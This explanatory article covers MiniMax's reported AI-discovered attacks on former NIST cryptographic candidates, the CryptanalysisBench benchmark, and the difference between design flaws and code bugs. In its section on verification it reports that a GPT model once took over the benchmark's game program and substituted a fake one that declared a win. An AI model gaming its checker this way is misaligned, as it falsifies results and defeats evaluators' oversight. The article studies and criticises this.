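# MiniMax's November 2026 release of cryptographic attacks found by its internal AI model

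## What MiniMax published, and the cryptography needed to follow it

In November 2026 the Chinese AI company MiniMax published a collection of attacks on cryptographic schemes, the mathematical procedures that keep data secret and show who sent it. MiniMax says an unreleased AI model, which it calls "MiniMax's Internal Model" (MIM), found most of them. The targets were old entries to standards competitions, designs from research papers, and puzzles that cryptographers publish to test how hard a problem is.

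MiniMax makes language, video, image and speech models, and its shares trade in Hong Kong. It released its flagship model, M4, on 3 December 2026, and the share price rose more than 40% the next day, according to 每日经济新闻's *股价大涨超40%！MiniMax，重磅发布* (2026).

### The release

MiniMax's post describing the work, *Practical cryptanalysis with MiniMax's latest Internal Model*, is dated 20 November 2026. MiniMax released technical papers and code the same day and announced the work on 22 November, according to TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (23 November 2026). In *MiniMax Says Its Secret AI Model Cracked Cryptographic Puzzles*, Faisal (2026) counts eight reports, with code that readers can run.

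Press accounts differ by a day or two on the date because they date different events. 第一财经's *MiniMax披露内部模型密码分析成果* (2026) puts the announcement on Sunday evening, citing MiniMax's official WeChat account. 高 (2026), in *国产模型扎进 AI4S 深水区，几毫秒破译尘封18年密码学悬案*, gives only 20 November. 凤凰网's *又一国产模型官宣，AI开始走进科学发现的核心地带* (2026) gives both dates, 20 November for the report and Sunday for the announcement.

MiniMax sorts its results by target. One group covers former candidates in competitions run by NIST, the US standards agency. In this group, the company reports the first practical attacks on several designs, including the hash functions Waterfall-256 and Blender-256 and the encryption schemes LOCKER and ROLLO-I. It also reports more than a dozen programming errors in code the designers supplied. The candidates come from CryptanalysisBench, a 2026 benchmark that tests AI models on attacking past NIST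 entries.

Another group of results covers designs that had passed peer review or won a competition. MiniMax says the model forged encrypted messages or recovered secret keys for several of these, and broke a longer version of one recent cipher than anyone had before. 网易智能's *MiniMax公布AI4S研究成果* (2026) gives the same general account. The remaining results are solutions to public challenges, which are instances of hard mathematical problems that organisers post for anyone to try. MiniMax reports solving dozens that had no published solution, at hundreds to tens of thousands of times the speed of the best earlier programs. For one of these challenges, the TII McEliece challenge, TechNode reports 94 recovered private keys, 55 of them for instances without a published solution.

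MiniMax also said that the findings do not affect the security of mainstream standards such as AES, RSA and SHA-256, according to IT之家's *MiniMax 利用最新内部模型破解多个密码学前沿方案，刷新国际挑战赛纪录* (2026). TechNode words this a little more narrowly, reporting that the published work does not establish attacks on those standards. Only the narrower claim can be checked against the list of targets. In 21世纪经济报道's *MiniMax攻破密码难题* (2026), industry experts similarly said that the public results contain no practical break of a mainstream scheme. An attack usually exploits features specific to one design, so a break of Waterfall-256 is no evidence against SHA-256, although both are hash functions with 256-bit outputs.

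### Ciphers, hashes and keys

Cryptanalysis is the search for weaknesses in the mathematical design of a scheme. It has little to do with stealing passwords, which thieves do by guessing, phishing or trying passwords that have already leaked. As 高 explains, a cryptanalyst normally starts with the full design. Designers publish how their schemes work, and only the key is secret.

凤凰网 compares cryptographic schemes to precautions with an important letter: encryption keeps others from reading it, a signature keeps others from writing in the sender's name, and authentication seals it so that nobody can swap the contents.

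A *block cipher* encrypts data in pieces of fixed size, using a secret key that sender and receiver share. AES, the US standard, works on 128 bits at a time. A block cipher repeats a fairly simple scrambling step, called a *round*, and mixes in material from the key each time. AES with a 128-bit key has ten rounds. A single round gives almost no protection, and the strength comes from the repetition. Cryptanalysts therefore practise on versions with fewer rounds. If the best attack reaches eight rounds of a sixteen-round cipher, the full cipher is still unbroken, and the other eight rounds are its safety margin.

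Encryption alone hides a message but does not stop an attacker from altering it. *Authenticated encryption* adds a short tag, which the sender computes from the key and the message, and the receiver rejects any message whose tag does not match. The attacker often aims for a forgery, which is a ciphertext with a valid tag that no key holder made. Cryptographers describe such attacks by the number of *queries* they need, meaning messages chosen by the attacker that the key holder must encrypt first. An attack that needs two queries is far easier to carry out than one that needs billions.

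A *hash function* uses no key. It turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length, which software uses as a stand-in for the input, for example to check that a download has arrived intact. A *collision* is a pair of different inputs with the same output. A 256-bit hash has 2^256 possible outputs and far more possible inputs, so collisions must exist. 高, who likens a hash to a fingerprint, goes too far in writing that the hashes of different contents cannot normally repeat. The designer promises only that nobody can find a collision. Anyone who finds one may be able to get approval for one document and later pass off another in its place.

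Two sides using a shared-key cipher need a way to share the key in the first place. Public-key cryptography solves this with a pair of keys. The owner gives the *public key* to everyone and keeps the *private key* secret. A mathematical problem links the two, so that computing the public key from the private key is easy but the reverse is meant to be infeasible. RSA, for example, relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. The worst attack on such a scheme is one that recovers the private key from the public key. In some schemes, an attacker can also succeed by finding an *equivalent* key, a different number that does the same job as the private key.

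Public-key operations are slow, so people use them only to agree on a short secret, then encrypt their messages with a fast cipher keyed by that secret. A *key encapsulation mechanism* is a way to agree on the secret. The receiver generates a key pair and publishes the public key. The sender uses it to produce a random secret and a ciphertext that wraps the secret, then sends the ciphertext. The receiver uses the private key to recover the secret from the ciphertext. An attacker who recovers the private key can therefore read every conversation set up with that key pair, while recovering one shared secret exposes only one conversation.

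A *digital signature* uses the key pair the other way round. The owner signs with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. Forging a signature means producing one that passes the check without having the private key.

Several of MiniMax's targets are *post-quantum* schemes, which are designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could factor numbers quickly, which would break RSA. Post-quantum schemes rest on other problems, many involving lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) or error-correcting codes, that their designers expect to stay hard even for a quantum computer. The schemes themselves run on ordinary computers, and an ordinary computer can break a weak one. MiniMax reports that its attacks on two post-quantum candidates, LOCKER and ROLLO-I, finish in seconds, and that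 the ROLLO-I attack runs on a single processor core.

### How to count strength

Cryptographers measure a scheme's strength by the work needed to break it, usually written as a power of two. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the number of keys to search. A scheme has "128-bit security" if the best known attack on it takes about 2^128 steps.

Small increases in the exponent greatly increase the search time. An attacker who manages 10^12 trials a second needs about one second for 2^40 trials, 20 hours for 2^56 (enough to try every key of DES, the US encryption standard from the 1970s), and 38,000 years for 2^80.

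A hash function with 256-bit outputs gives only 128 bits of protection against collisions, for the same reason that shared birthdays are common. In a group of 23 people, the odds are slightly better than even that two share a birthday, because 23 people make 253 pairs. Similarly, an attacker who hashes N inputs gets about N²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1 in 2^256. A match becomes likely when N² is about 2^256, which means N is about 2^128. This search is *generic*, meaning that it works on any 256-bit hash function, however good, because it doesn't use the function's internal structure.

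Nobody can carry out 2^128 trials, or about 3.4 × 10^38. At 10^12 trials a second, they would take about 3.4 × 10^26 seconds, or 10^19 years, while the universe is roughly 1.4 × 10^10 years old.

Now compare MiniMax's figure for Waterfall-256, which is a collision in 0.045 seconds on one processor core. In that time even the imaginary attacker gets through only 4.5 × 10^10 hashes, or about 2^35. The chance that two of them match by luck is about 1 in 2^186. So neither luck nor fast hardware can explain the result, and the program must be exploiting a defect that makes some inputs collide far more often than they should. (The 0.045 seconds is the running time of the finished attack. It leaves out however long the model took to find it.)

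### Flaws and bugs, theory and practice

The defect could be a *design flaw* or an *implementation bug*. A design flaw is a weakness in the scheme itself, so every correct implementation has it, and the only fix is to change the scheme. An implementation bug is an error in one piece of code, and once that code is corrected, the scheme is as strong as it was before.

A flaw in a cryptographic design and a bug in its code can produce the same impressive demonstration. Earlier AI models had attacked Blender-256 only through bugs in its C code related to the computer's word size, and such attacks are not evidence about Blender's design. MiniMax reports that MIM found those bugs and also broke the underlying construction. In the signature scheme DRS, the fault was one mistyped operator in the official code. It let the model forge signatures, but correcting the operator fixes the problem without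 changing the mathematics of DRS.

The bugs in MiniMax's results are in *reference code*, the program that designers publish to show how their scheme works. Such a bug can harm people who copied the code, but not necessarily those who wrote their own from the specification. 凤凰网 similarly notes that structural attacks and code bugs both have research value but mean different things for security. MiniMax defines cryptanalysis as work on the design rather than a search for coding errors, but its findings include many coding errors, so readers have to check which kind each finding is.

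The other distinction is about how much computation an attack takes. A *practical attack* is one that somebody has run to completion on real hardware at the stated parameters. A *theoretical attack* is an argument that breaking the scheme takes less work than its designers promised, though still too much to carry out. Suppose a scheme's designers promise that breaking it takes 2^128 trials, and someone finds a method that takes 2^100. That is 268 million times less work, and cryptographers would say the scheme is broken, even though the attacker with 10^12 trials a second would still need 40 billion years.

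Experts give theoretical attacks a lot of weight when they judge a design, because attacks tend to improve and a standards agency has no reason to adopt a scheme that is already less secure than promised. But these attacks put nobody's data at risk until they become practical. Much of the work MiniMax reports consists of turning theoretical attacks into practical ones. Waterfall-256, for example, already had a theoretical collision attack, but nobody had produced two colliding messages.

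The words "at the stated parameters" also matter, because a practical attack can break a cipher with half its rounds, or a challenge with deliberately small numbers, while the full-size version remains impractical to break.

### How NIST competitions work

NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, writes cryptographic standards for the US government that much of the world follows. Since the late 1990s it has chosen several of them by open contest. NIST publishes its requirements and invites designs from anybody. Each team submits a specification, reference code, test values and an argument for why the scheme is secure. NIST posts the submissions, and cryptographers, including rival teams, try to break them. After about a year, NIST drops most of the entries and opens another round for the rest, whose designers may make small repairs. After choosing a winner, it drafts a standard,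 takes comments and publishes the final text.

CryptanalysisBench draws on four of these contests.

| Contest | Entries in the first round | Entries NIST chose |
|---|---|---|
| AES (block cipher) | 15 in 1998 | 1 in 2000 |
| SHA-3 (hash function) | 51 in 2008 | 1 in 2012 |
| Post-quantum cryptography | 69 in 2017 | 4 in 2022, 1 more in 2025 |
| Lightweight cryptography, for small devices | 56 in 2019 | 1 in 2023 |

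Elimination doesn't prove that a scheme is weak, since there are so few places that most entries have to lose. Practical attacks eliminate some within weeks, and a theoretical attack is enough to eliminate others. Many are eliminated without any known attack because they are slow, their keys are too big, they rely on a problem too new for anyone to trust, or a rival does the same thing better.

A design that stays unbroken after leaving a contest is not proven strong either, because cryptanalysts put most of their effort into the entries still competing, where a result can change the outcome. Waterfall-256 and Blender-256 were candidates in the first round of the SHA-3 contest, which ran from December 2008 to July 2009, and neither was among the 14 designs that advanced. 高 writes that the candidates MiniMax attacked had been through many years of strict public review by the world's best cryptographers,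 and counts 18 years for Waterfall-256. The count is right, but for most of that time hardly anyone can have had much reason to study the design. "No known practical attack" therefore means much less for Waterfall-256 than for AES, which cryptographers have been attacking continuously since 1998. It means more for ROLLO than for Waterfall-256, because ROLLO reached the second round of the post-quantum contest.

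## How the benchmark tests a model, and what running code can prove

MiniMax took its first group of targets from CryptanalysisBench, a collection of 191 tasks that each ask an AI model to break one cryptographic scheme. In *CryptanalysisBench*, Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026) describe how they built the collection and how well five models did on it. Five of the eight authors work at universities and three at Anthropic, which made three of the five models. None works at MiniMax, so the company did not write the tasks itself.

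### The two tiers

Most of the tasks come from the four NIST contests: 15 block ciphers from the AES contest, 50 hash functions from SHA-3, 55 authenticated encryption schemes from the lightweight contest, and 63 post-quantum schemes. The benchmark leaves out the contest winners, except for AES. It also includes eight schemes from elsewhere, such as the widely used stream cipher ChaCha and FEAL-4, a 1987 cipher now used mainly as a textbook example of how to break ciphers.

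Tier 1 contains the 49 schemes with a known practical attack. Tier 2 contains the other 142, of which 135 are contest entries and 7 are production-strength ciphers such as AES and ChaCha.

Tier 2 includes schemes that have resisted years of serious study, schemes with a theoretical attack, and schemes that dropped out of a contest early and have had little attention since. Fluri and colleagues think it plausible that practical attacks on the neglected schemes exist and that nobody has looked for them. They put a scheme in Tier 2 when they could not find a practical attack in the literature. They list four exceptions (RankSign, Rainbow, SHAMATA and DAGS), which have practical attacks that were too slow for Tier 1. MiniMax's description of the tier as schemes with "no known practical attacks" is nearly right, but it omits these exceptions.

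Since many of these schemes are probably too hard to break at full strength, the benchmark also includes three weaker versions of each, with fewer rounds, smaller keys or other reduced parameters. These were meant to allow attacks taking 2^30 to 2^40 steps on the easy version, 2^40 to 2^60 on the medium one and 2^60 to 2^80 on the hard one. Where cryptographers had no established way of weakening a scheme, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the parameters, sometimes badly. Breaking one weakened version of the hash function Twister is no evidence about Twister itself, because that version ignored the last part of the message, so messages that differed only there would collide.

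For the seven production ciphers, the benchmark also includes a harder challenge, with as many rounds as a published attack can break in theory. For AES that means seven of the ten rounds, where the best attack takes about 2^99 steps. A practical attack on seven rounds would be a major result.

### How a task runs

Each task is a game between the model and a second program that holds the keys. The two run in separate containers, so the model can't read the keys from memory. The model gets the scheme's full C code, instructions for the game, and a tool for sending requests, for example to encrypt a message it chooses.

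The model then picks a game. Depending on the scheme, it may try to recover a key, forge a message or find a collision. In another kind of game, the model submits two messages, the program encrypts one at random, and the model has to identify which. If the scheme is good, the model can only guess. A win in any one game counts as a break, so recovering the full key scores the same as reliably identifying which message was encrypted.

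The model has two hours, eight processor cores and 20 GB of memory to produce a script that plays the game without help. A checking program then runs the script against fresh secrets, also for up to two hours. When the goal is a key, a forgery or a collision, one correct answer is enough. In the guessing games, random guessing wins half the time, so the script plays 20 times and must win at least 17, which would happen about 0.13% of the time by random guessing. Fluri and colleagues gave each model two runs at every task and counted the scheme as broken if either run succeeded.

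The instructions also tell the model that an efficient attack exists. For much of Tier 2, nobody knows whether that is true.

### Memory or reasoning

A model that breaks an old scheme may be repeating an attack from its training data. The benchmark only partly guards against this. Models can use the internet to install software, but the instructions forbid them to search for the target or attacks on it, and the authors found no such searches in the logs. They also read the models' working on the Tier 1 successes to separate recalled attacks from rediscovered ones.

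This can't catch everything. The Claude models named the classic attack on FEAL-4 before reading far into the code, but a model can also use a memorised attack without naming it. The instruction not to recall solutions may encourage this. In one run, Mythos 5 wrote that the scheme "was broken, known attacks exist. But I must work from first principles".

Knowing the attack helps less than one might expect, though. When Fluri and colleagues gave three models a description of the known attack on each Tier 1 scheme, Opus 4.8 went from 36 breaks to 45, but Sonnet 5 only went from 37 to 40, and Mythos 5 from 42 to 44. The models never opened the description on close to half of the tasks they solved. On the tasks they still failed, the hard part was usually writing code that worked within the time limit.

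The best test of memory is AIMer, a signature scheme that won a Korean post-quantum competition. *Magic Pot* (Biryukov, García Fernández and Udovenko, 2026) presented an attack on its core function in May 2026, and every training cutoff that the models' makers had disclosed was January 2026 or earlier. In the benchmark's version of the problem, a program applies the function to one hidden secret and to public values that the model chooses. The fewer public values the model may use, the harder it is to work out the secret. The attack in *Magic Pot* can recover the secret with 11 values in about 33 hours.

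Fluri and colleagues tested six models on this. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 succeeded when they could use about 256 values, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 succeeded with 150 and with 25, and no model succeeded with 15 or 11. All the successful attacks used simpler algebra than the method in *Magic Pot*, so the models probably worked them out on their own, but they fell well short of the best human attack. The results are also noisy. Mythos 5 failed with 256 values and succeeded with 25, although more values should make the problem easier.

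MiniMax chose Tier 2 because its targets usually have no complete practical attack that a model could have memorized. A model could still take a memorized theoretical attack, such as the one on Waterfall-256, and make it practical.

### How earlier models scored

| Model | Tier 1 (of 49) | Tier 2 at full strength (of 135) | Tier 2 in any version (of 142) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 6 | 24 |
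| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 8 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 9 | 29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 10 | 31 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 12 | 61 |

Fluri and colleagues give the full-strength results as percentages, from 4.4% to 8.9%, which correspond to the counts above.

The five models solved between 6 and 12 Tier 2 tasks, and the strongest solved 12. 高 writes that the strongest model of the time could solve only 6 to 12, though the Chinese sentence can also mean "the strongest models", which would be correct for schemes at full strength. When Fluri and colleagues gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours instead of two, it broke 47 of the 49 schemes in Tier 1 and 21 of the 135 in Tier 2 at full strength.

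These full-strength scores are weak evidence about cryptographic designs, because most of the wins came from faulty code. The benchmark keeps each scheme's reference code as its designers submitted it, bugs included. Between them, the five models broke 14 Tier 2 schemes at full strength in the two-hour runs. They broke ten of these, including Blender and LOCKER, through bugs in the reference code. Two more, LIMA and DAGS, were breakable because the specification left out something that matters for security, so a programmer could follow it faithfully and still write insecure code.

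Only two schemes, SpoC and KINDI, had a real flaw in the design. SpoC, an authenticated encryption scheme, handles empty messages badly. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found that two queries were enough to recover its 128-bit key. KINDI is a key encapsulation mechanism whose designers left out a standard safety check and supplied a proof that the scheme didn't need it. Mythos 5 found an attack that showed the proof was wrong. As far as the authors know, both flaws were new.

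The extra time did not change this picture much. Most of the nine additional full-strength breaks in the sixteen-hour run were again implementation defects.

### MIM's missing total

MiniMax reports that it tested MIM on Tier 2 only, with "the same setup as the original paper". Fluri and colleagues used both a two-hour and a sixteen-hour limit, and in its account of the run, MiniMax doesn't say which limit it used.

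Some of the results in that account must also come from work outside the standard benchmark. MiniMax repaired bugs in the LOCKER and ROLLO-I code before attacking the mathematics, but the benchmark leaves bugs in place. ROLLO-I isn't one of the 191 tasks, although the three schemes that merged to form ROLLO are. 高 adds that MIM had public papers to work from as well as the reference code. That would be another difference, because models taking the benchmark may not look up work on their target.

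MiniMax gives no total score for the run. It presents its results as examples, and neither TechNode nor 高 reports a total.

Readers can't calculate a model's success rate from a list of its successes. Suppose two models each attempt all 135 contest entries. Model A breaks 8 and model B breaks 40, but each model's developer publishes only its six best results. The two lists may look equally impressive, even though A's success rate is about 6% and B's is about 30%.

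The number of attempts matters too. If a model has a 5% chance of breaking a scheme in one run, it has about a 10% chance of breaking it at least once in two runs, and a 92% chance in fifty. A company that kept trying and published only what worked could make a weak model look strong. There is no evidence that MiniMax did this, but a list of examples can't rule it out.

The examples give a rough minimum for MIM's score. MiniMax names 13 benchmark schemes in its account of Tier 2. For six of them (Waterfall, Blender, LOCKER, DRS, RQC and LAC), it describes an attack that looks good enough to win one of the games. If all six came from the benchmark run, MIM scored at least 4.4%, the same as GLM-5.2. If all 13 were wins, the figure would be 9.6%, slightly above Mythos 5's score with two hours and well below its score with sixteen. The true total could be much higher than 13, but the published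 figures can't establish 高's claim that MiniMax broke through the earlier models' ceiling.

The kind of break is easier to compare, because a new attack on a design is an achievement however many failures came before it. In their two-hour runs, the earlier models found two design flaws in full-strength schemes, but they beat Blender-256 and LOCKER only through bugs, and Mythos 5 found a cryptanalytic attack only on a weakened version of Waterfall-256. MiniMax reports breaking the underlying mathematics of all three schemes. If those reports are right, MIM got further on them than the models in the paper did, though possibly with more time or more attempts.

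### What a working attack settles

MiniMax argues that cryptanalysis is a clean test of reasoning and leaves no room for hallucination, because "the script either recovers the target secret or it does not".

Running code is strong evidence that a practical attack works, which is useful because AI models can produce mathematics that looks convincing and is wrong. Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, describes getting surprising "results" from an unreleased model and warns that an apparent new result may not be real. Experts can also take a while to check arguments on paper. According to the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever (2026), a possible fast quantum attack on the dihedral coset problem alarmed people for about a week before a later paper apparently refuted it. Anyone can check a collision right away by hashing the two messages and comparing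 the outputs.

A failed script is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because the model may only have run out of time. No model in the two-hour runs broke SIKE, WalnutDSA or Compact-LWE, all of which have known practical attacks. With sixteen hours, Mythos 5 broke SIKE and WalnutDSA. The longer limit turned 57 of its Tier 2 failures into successes, and in about 49 of those cases the model had already found the weakness in the two-hour run.

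A reported success is reliable only if the program that checks it is reliable. In an early version of the benchmark, a GPT model took over the program that ran the game and set up a fake one, which reported that the model had won, and the verifier accepted this. Publishing code, as MiniMax did, is a good remedy because outsiders can run it on their own machines. TechNode reports that MiniMax's own research team verified the findings. In addition to a working script, a cryptographer who spoke to 高 wanted a clear statement of what the attacker can see, a full account of the time, memory and data required, results that repeat reliably in an ordinary environment, and a third-party review.

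If the script works on someone else's machine, that shows the attack succeeds against that code with those parameters, but the flaw could still be in either the design or the code. To find out which, someone has to compare the code with the specification, correct any errors and run the attack again. MiniMax's repairs to the LOCKER code therefore count in its favour, even though they depart from the benchmark's rules.

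Running code also cannot show that an attack is new. When Mythos 5 broke SIKE, its script recovered the secret using a method that Castryck and Decru had already published. The only way to check novelty is to search the literature and ask specialists, so Fluri and colleagues say that the SpoC and KINDI flaws are new to the best of their knowledge. MiniMax's claim that its attacks are the "first practical" ones needs the same qualification.

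Theoretical attacks are the hardest to verify, because nobody can run them at full size. MiniMax's results include some on longer versions of a block cipher called ARADI. A researcher can run such an attack on a smaller version and estimate how the number of steps grows, but the growth may be far from regular. The best attacks on AES take roughly 2^16 steps for five rounds and 2^40 for six. The best known attack on seven rounds takes about 2^100 steps, nearly 70 billion times the roughly 2^64 that extending the pattern would give.

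Experts can disagree about such estimates for years. *Notes on recent speculation that a mceliece348864 key-recovery attack* (Classic McEliece Team, 2026) lists a long series of enthusiastic papers on algebraic attacks, which turn a cipher into a system of equations and try to solve it. A 2002 paper called its attacks "an important threat for ciphers" such as AES, but nobody has yet broken AES that way.

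## Attacks on the designs of former NIST candidates

MiniMax reports that MIM broke the mathematics of four former NIST candidates: the hash functions Waterfall-256 and Blender-256, and the post-quantum schemes LOCKER and ROLLO-I. Cryptographers had already published attacks on Waterfall-256, Blender-256 and ROLLO-I that would take between 2^67 and 2^71 steps. That was far fewer than the designers had promised an attack would need, but still too many to be worth running. MiniMax says that MIM's attacks take seconds or less.

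An attack of 2^70 steps is roughly a hundred times bigger than the one that produced the first collision in SHA-1, an older US standard. A team from Google and the Dutch research institute CWI found that collision in 2017 with about 2^63 hash computations, which took thousands of years of processor time. A rich enough organisation could probably run a 2^70-step attack today, but it would have little reason to spend the money on a hash function that nobody uses.

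### Waterfall-256

Bob Hattersley of Opta Consulting designed Waterfall. His specification, *Waterfall Hash* (Hattersley, 2008), is dated 15 October 2008. NIST received 64 designs that month and accepted 51 of them, including Waterfall, into the first round on 10 December.

Nine days later, *Collision Attack on the Waterfall Hash Function* (Fluhrer, 2008) presented a way to find collisions with about 2^70 work. The generic search described earlier needs about 2^128 hashes for a 256-bit output, so the attack would reduce the work by a factor of about 2^58, or nearly 300 quadrillion. Fluhrer wrote that the method "appears to" work and that, "if correct", Waterfall would fall short of its requirements.

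Fluhrer's estimate is the same for every output size, even though a generic search on the 512-bit version would take 2^256 hashes. This suggests that the problem lies in the hash function's internal state, which the function updates with each piece of the message and finally turns into the output. If two messages lead to the same internal state, their outputs will match whatever their length.

Hattersley conceded that Waterfall was broken and withdrew it from the contest, which left cryptanalysts little reason to attack it again. The *Waterfall* page of the ECRYPT Hash Function Website, a European research network's public catalogue of the SHA-3 entries and the attacks on them, lists only Fluhrer's attack.

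高 writes that nobody had really broken Waterfall in the 18 years since the contest, which is true only of practical attacks. 高 also writes that the theoretical attack would have kept a supercomputer busy for more than ten thousand years, which looks too high. Taking ten thousand years to do 2^70 steps means doing fewer than 4 billion a second, which is slow for a supercomputer even if each step is a complete hash. At the 10^12 steps a second used in earlier examples, the attack would take 37 years.

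MiniMax says that MIM produced the first real collisions, for all of Waterfall's output lengths, in 0.045 seconds on one processor core. 高 adds that the fastest pair took 3.5 milliseconds and that the reliable version takes just under 0.05 seconds.

The general idea is differential cryptanalysis, an old technique in which the attacker takes two messages that differ in a few chosen places and follows the difference through the function. Cryptographers usually measure the difference with XOR, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Some steps leave the difference unchanged, such as XORing the same constant into both messages. Other steps, such as multiplication or table lookups, change it in ways that depend on the data.

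In a good hash function, the second kind of step quickly dominates. A change of one input bit soon affects about half of the internal state, and the attacker can no longer track it. But if the attacker finds a pattern of changes that stays small, much less has to cancel before the two computations agree again. Suppose a pattern cancels itself out in one of every million pairs. The attacker then needs to try only about a million pairs that differ in that pattern, which takes a computer about a second, instead of 2^128 unrelated messages.

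According to 高, Waterfall mixes the message through three internal sequences of different lengths, then combines them into the output. MIM found a pattern of input changes that does not spread through the mixing. It also found a way to cancel the remaining difference at the combining stage in one pass instead of the usual two, and a way to narrow the candidates that made each step of the search 256 times smaller.

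These improvements have to explain why MIM's attack takes at least 2^42 (about 4 trillion) times less computation than Fluhrer's estimate of 2^70. The attack takes 0.045 seconds, in which a 4 GHz core goes through about 180 million clock cycles, or less than 2^28. Making the search 256 times smaller once would only bring 2^70 down to 2^62. Either that 256-fold reduction applies at many steps in a row or the pattern itself accounts for most of the speedup, but it is unclear from 高's description which is the case.

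MIM must have found a much better attack than the one Fluhrer published, because faster code for the same method could not account for a speedup by a factor of 4 trillion.

MiniMax calls this a "blind run", and 高 writes that the model got no hints. But if the public papers it had to work from included Fluhrer's, MIM started with the information that Waterfall had a weakness and roughly what kind. It would still have had to find the other 42 powers of two.

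### Blender-256

Colin Bradbury submitted Blender to the same contest, and it was also eliminated in the first round. MiniMax writes that Blender's full-round collision resistance "had remained unbroken since submission". The published record from 2008 and 2009 doesn't support this, at least as cryptographers normally use the word "unbroken".

The ECRYPT Hash Function Website's *Blender* page lists six attacks by four sets of researchers. Two of the attacks came close to a collision and included worked examples. Vlastimil Klima published a *near-collision*, a pair of messages whose outputs differ in only a few bits. Xu and Li (2008), in *Semi-free start collision attack on Blender*, published a pair of messages that collide only if Blender starts from a different internal state than the one its specification fixes. In a semi-free-start attack, the attacker chooses this state. Xu and Li set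 it to all zeros, and they describe their attack's complexity as trivial. Neither result breaks Blender itself, but designers consider both bad signs.

Three more of the attacks find *preimages*, which are messages that produce a given output. This is normally much harder than finding a collision, because the attacker has to match one particular value. For a good 256-bit hash, it takes about 2^256 trials. Florian Mendel's attack would take about 2^136, which is impractical but still means that the design clearly fails the contest's standards.

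The last entry matters most here. In 2009 Klima described a collision attack on the whole function that takes about 10 × 2^(n/4) steps, where n is the output length in bits. His preimage attack takes the same number. For Blender-256 this is 10 × 2^64 steps, or about 2^67, whereas the design should have required 2^128 for a collision. The collision attack takes less computation than Fluhrer's attack on Waterfall.

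A theoretical collision attack on full Blender-256 appeared within months of the design's submission. MiniMax's use of "unbroken" is correct only if the word means that nobody had shown an actual pair of colliding messages. MiniMax does mention the earlier theoretical work on Waterfall, so it describes the two schemes quite differently even though they were in much the same position.

Klima's formula gives an even lower figure of 10 × 2^56 steps for the attack on the smallest version of Blender, which has 224-bit outputs. That is about a fourteenth of the number of hash computations used to find the SHA-1 collision of 2017. If the estimate is right, a well-funded team could have produced a Blender collision years ago, but probably nobody thought it was worth doing.

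MiniMax reports that MIM finds full-round collisions in Blender-256 in 0.36 to 2.3 seconds on a single core. Even 2.3 seconds is only about 2^33 clock cycles, so this attack takes about 2^34 (17 billion) times less computation than Klima's. As with Waterfall, an improvement of that size requires a new idea or a large extension of an old one. MiniMax announced the running times but not the method, so it is unclear whether MIM's attack builds on Klima's.

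Earlier AI models exploited word-size bugs in Blender's C code, rather than flaws in its design. A word is the unit in which a processor handles numbers. Many programs from 2008 assume 32-bit words, but on a modern machine the same C code may use 64-bit ones. Hash functions rely on numbers wrapping around. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to the largest possible number gives 0, as on a car's odometer. A 64-bit variable keeps the extra digit, and later steps may mix it back in. The program still runs and its output looks like a hash, but it no longer computes the function that the designer specified.

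A collision in a program that implements Blender incorrectly is a collision in a different function. If MIM broke Blender's design, its two messages will also collide in a corrected implementation, ideally one written from the specification and checked against the test values in Bradbury's submission.

### LOCKER, ROLLO-I and the rank decoding problem

LOCKER is a key encapsulation mechanism from 2017. After the first round of the post-quantum contest, its designers merged it with two similar entries, LAKE and Ouroboros-R, to make ROLLO. ROLLO-I is the part from LAKE. NIST dropped ROLLO at the end of the second round, in July 2020.

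All of these schemes use error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that a receiver can correct errors introduced by a noisy channel. In code-based cryptography, the sender adds errors to the encoded message on purpose, and only the holder of the private key has the information needed to correct them efficiently. An attacker has to find the errors using only the altered message and a public description of the code.

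That is possible only if the error is small in some sense, because otherwise many different errors would fit. In older schemes such as McEliece, an error is small if it affects few positions. LOCKER and ROLLO instead measure an error's size by its *rank*. Each position of the word holds a block of bits. Suppose the word has four positions and the error is 110, 011, 101 and 110. The error affects every position, so it is as large as possible by the older measure. But the third block is the XOR of the first two, and the fourth repeats the first. Two blocks are enough to generate all four, so the error has rank 2.

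The *rank decoding problem* is to find an error of low rank that explains a given damaged word. Someone attacking McEliece can guess which positions are undamaged and work from those, but a low-rank error may leave no undamaged positions. Searching therefore takes much longer, so designers can use smaller parameters. The 2019 version of ROLLO-I-128 has a public key of 465 bytes, compared with 261,120 bytes for the smallest version of Classic McEliece.

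An attacker can also use algebra instead of searching. The unknown parts of the error become variables, and the code gives equations they must satisfy. These equations are hard to solve because they multiply variables together. The attacker can treat each product as a new variable, which makes the equations linear, and then solve them by elimination.

With 100 variables, there are 75,287,520 products of five different variables, and each product needs its own column in the matrix the attacker has to solve. Before 2019, most cryptographers thought the number of columns made algebraic attacks useless against rank-metric schemes of realistic size.

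In *An algebraic attack on rank metric code-based cryptosystems* (2019), Magali Bardet and colleagues found additional equations that are easy to compute and make the full system of equations much easier to solve. In *Improvements of algebraic attacks for solving the rank decoding and MinRank problems* (2020), Bardet and a partly different group reduced the computation required much further. For some parameters, the attack only required solving a large linear system.

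| Version | Steps the designers promised | Bardet and colleagues, 2019 | Bardet and colleagues, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROLLO-I-128 | 2^128 | 2^117 | 2^71 |
| ROLLO-I-192 | 2^192 | 2^144 | 2^87 |
| ROLLO-I-256 | 2^256 | 2^197 | 2^151 |

ROLLO's designers responded in 2020 with larger parameters, which increased the public key of ROLLO-I-128 from 465 to 696 bytes. NIST still decided that the security of rank-metric schemes needed more study, and dropped ROLLO.

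According to 高's article, the ROLLO-I-128 that MIM broke is the 2019 version, whose parameters the designers had replaced six years earlier because of the algebraic attacks. MiniMax's announcement gives no year for the version and doesn't mention the work of Bardet and colleagues in its account of the two schemes. Its claim that neither scheme had a *practical* key-recovery attack is compatible with that work, since nobody ran the 2^71 steps. But a reader who saw only the announcement could easily think that ROLLO-I-128 had no known serious weakness before MIM broke it.

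### What MIM did to the matrix

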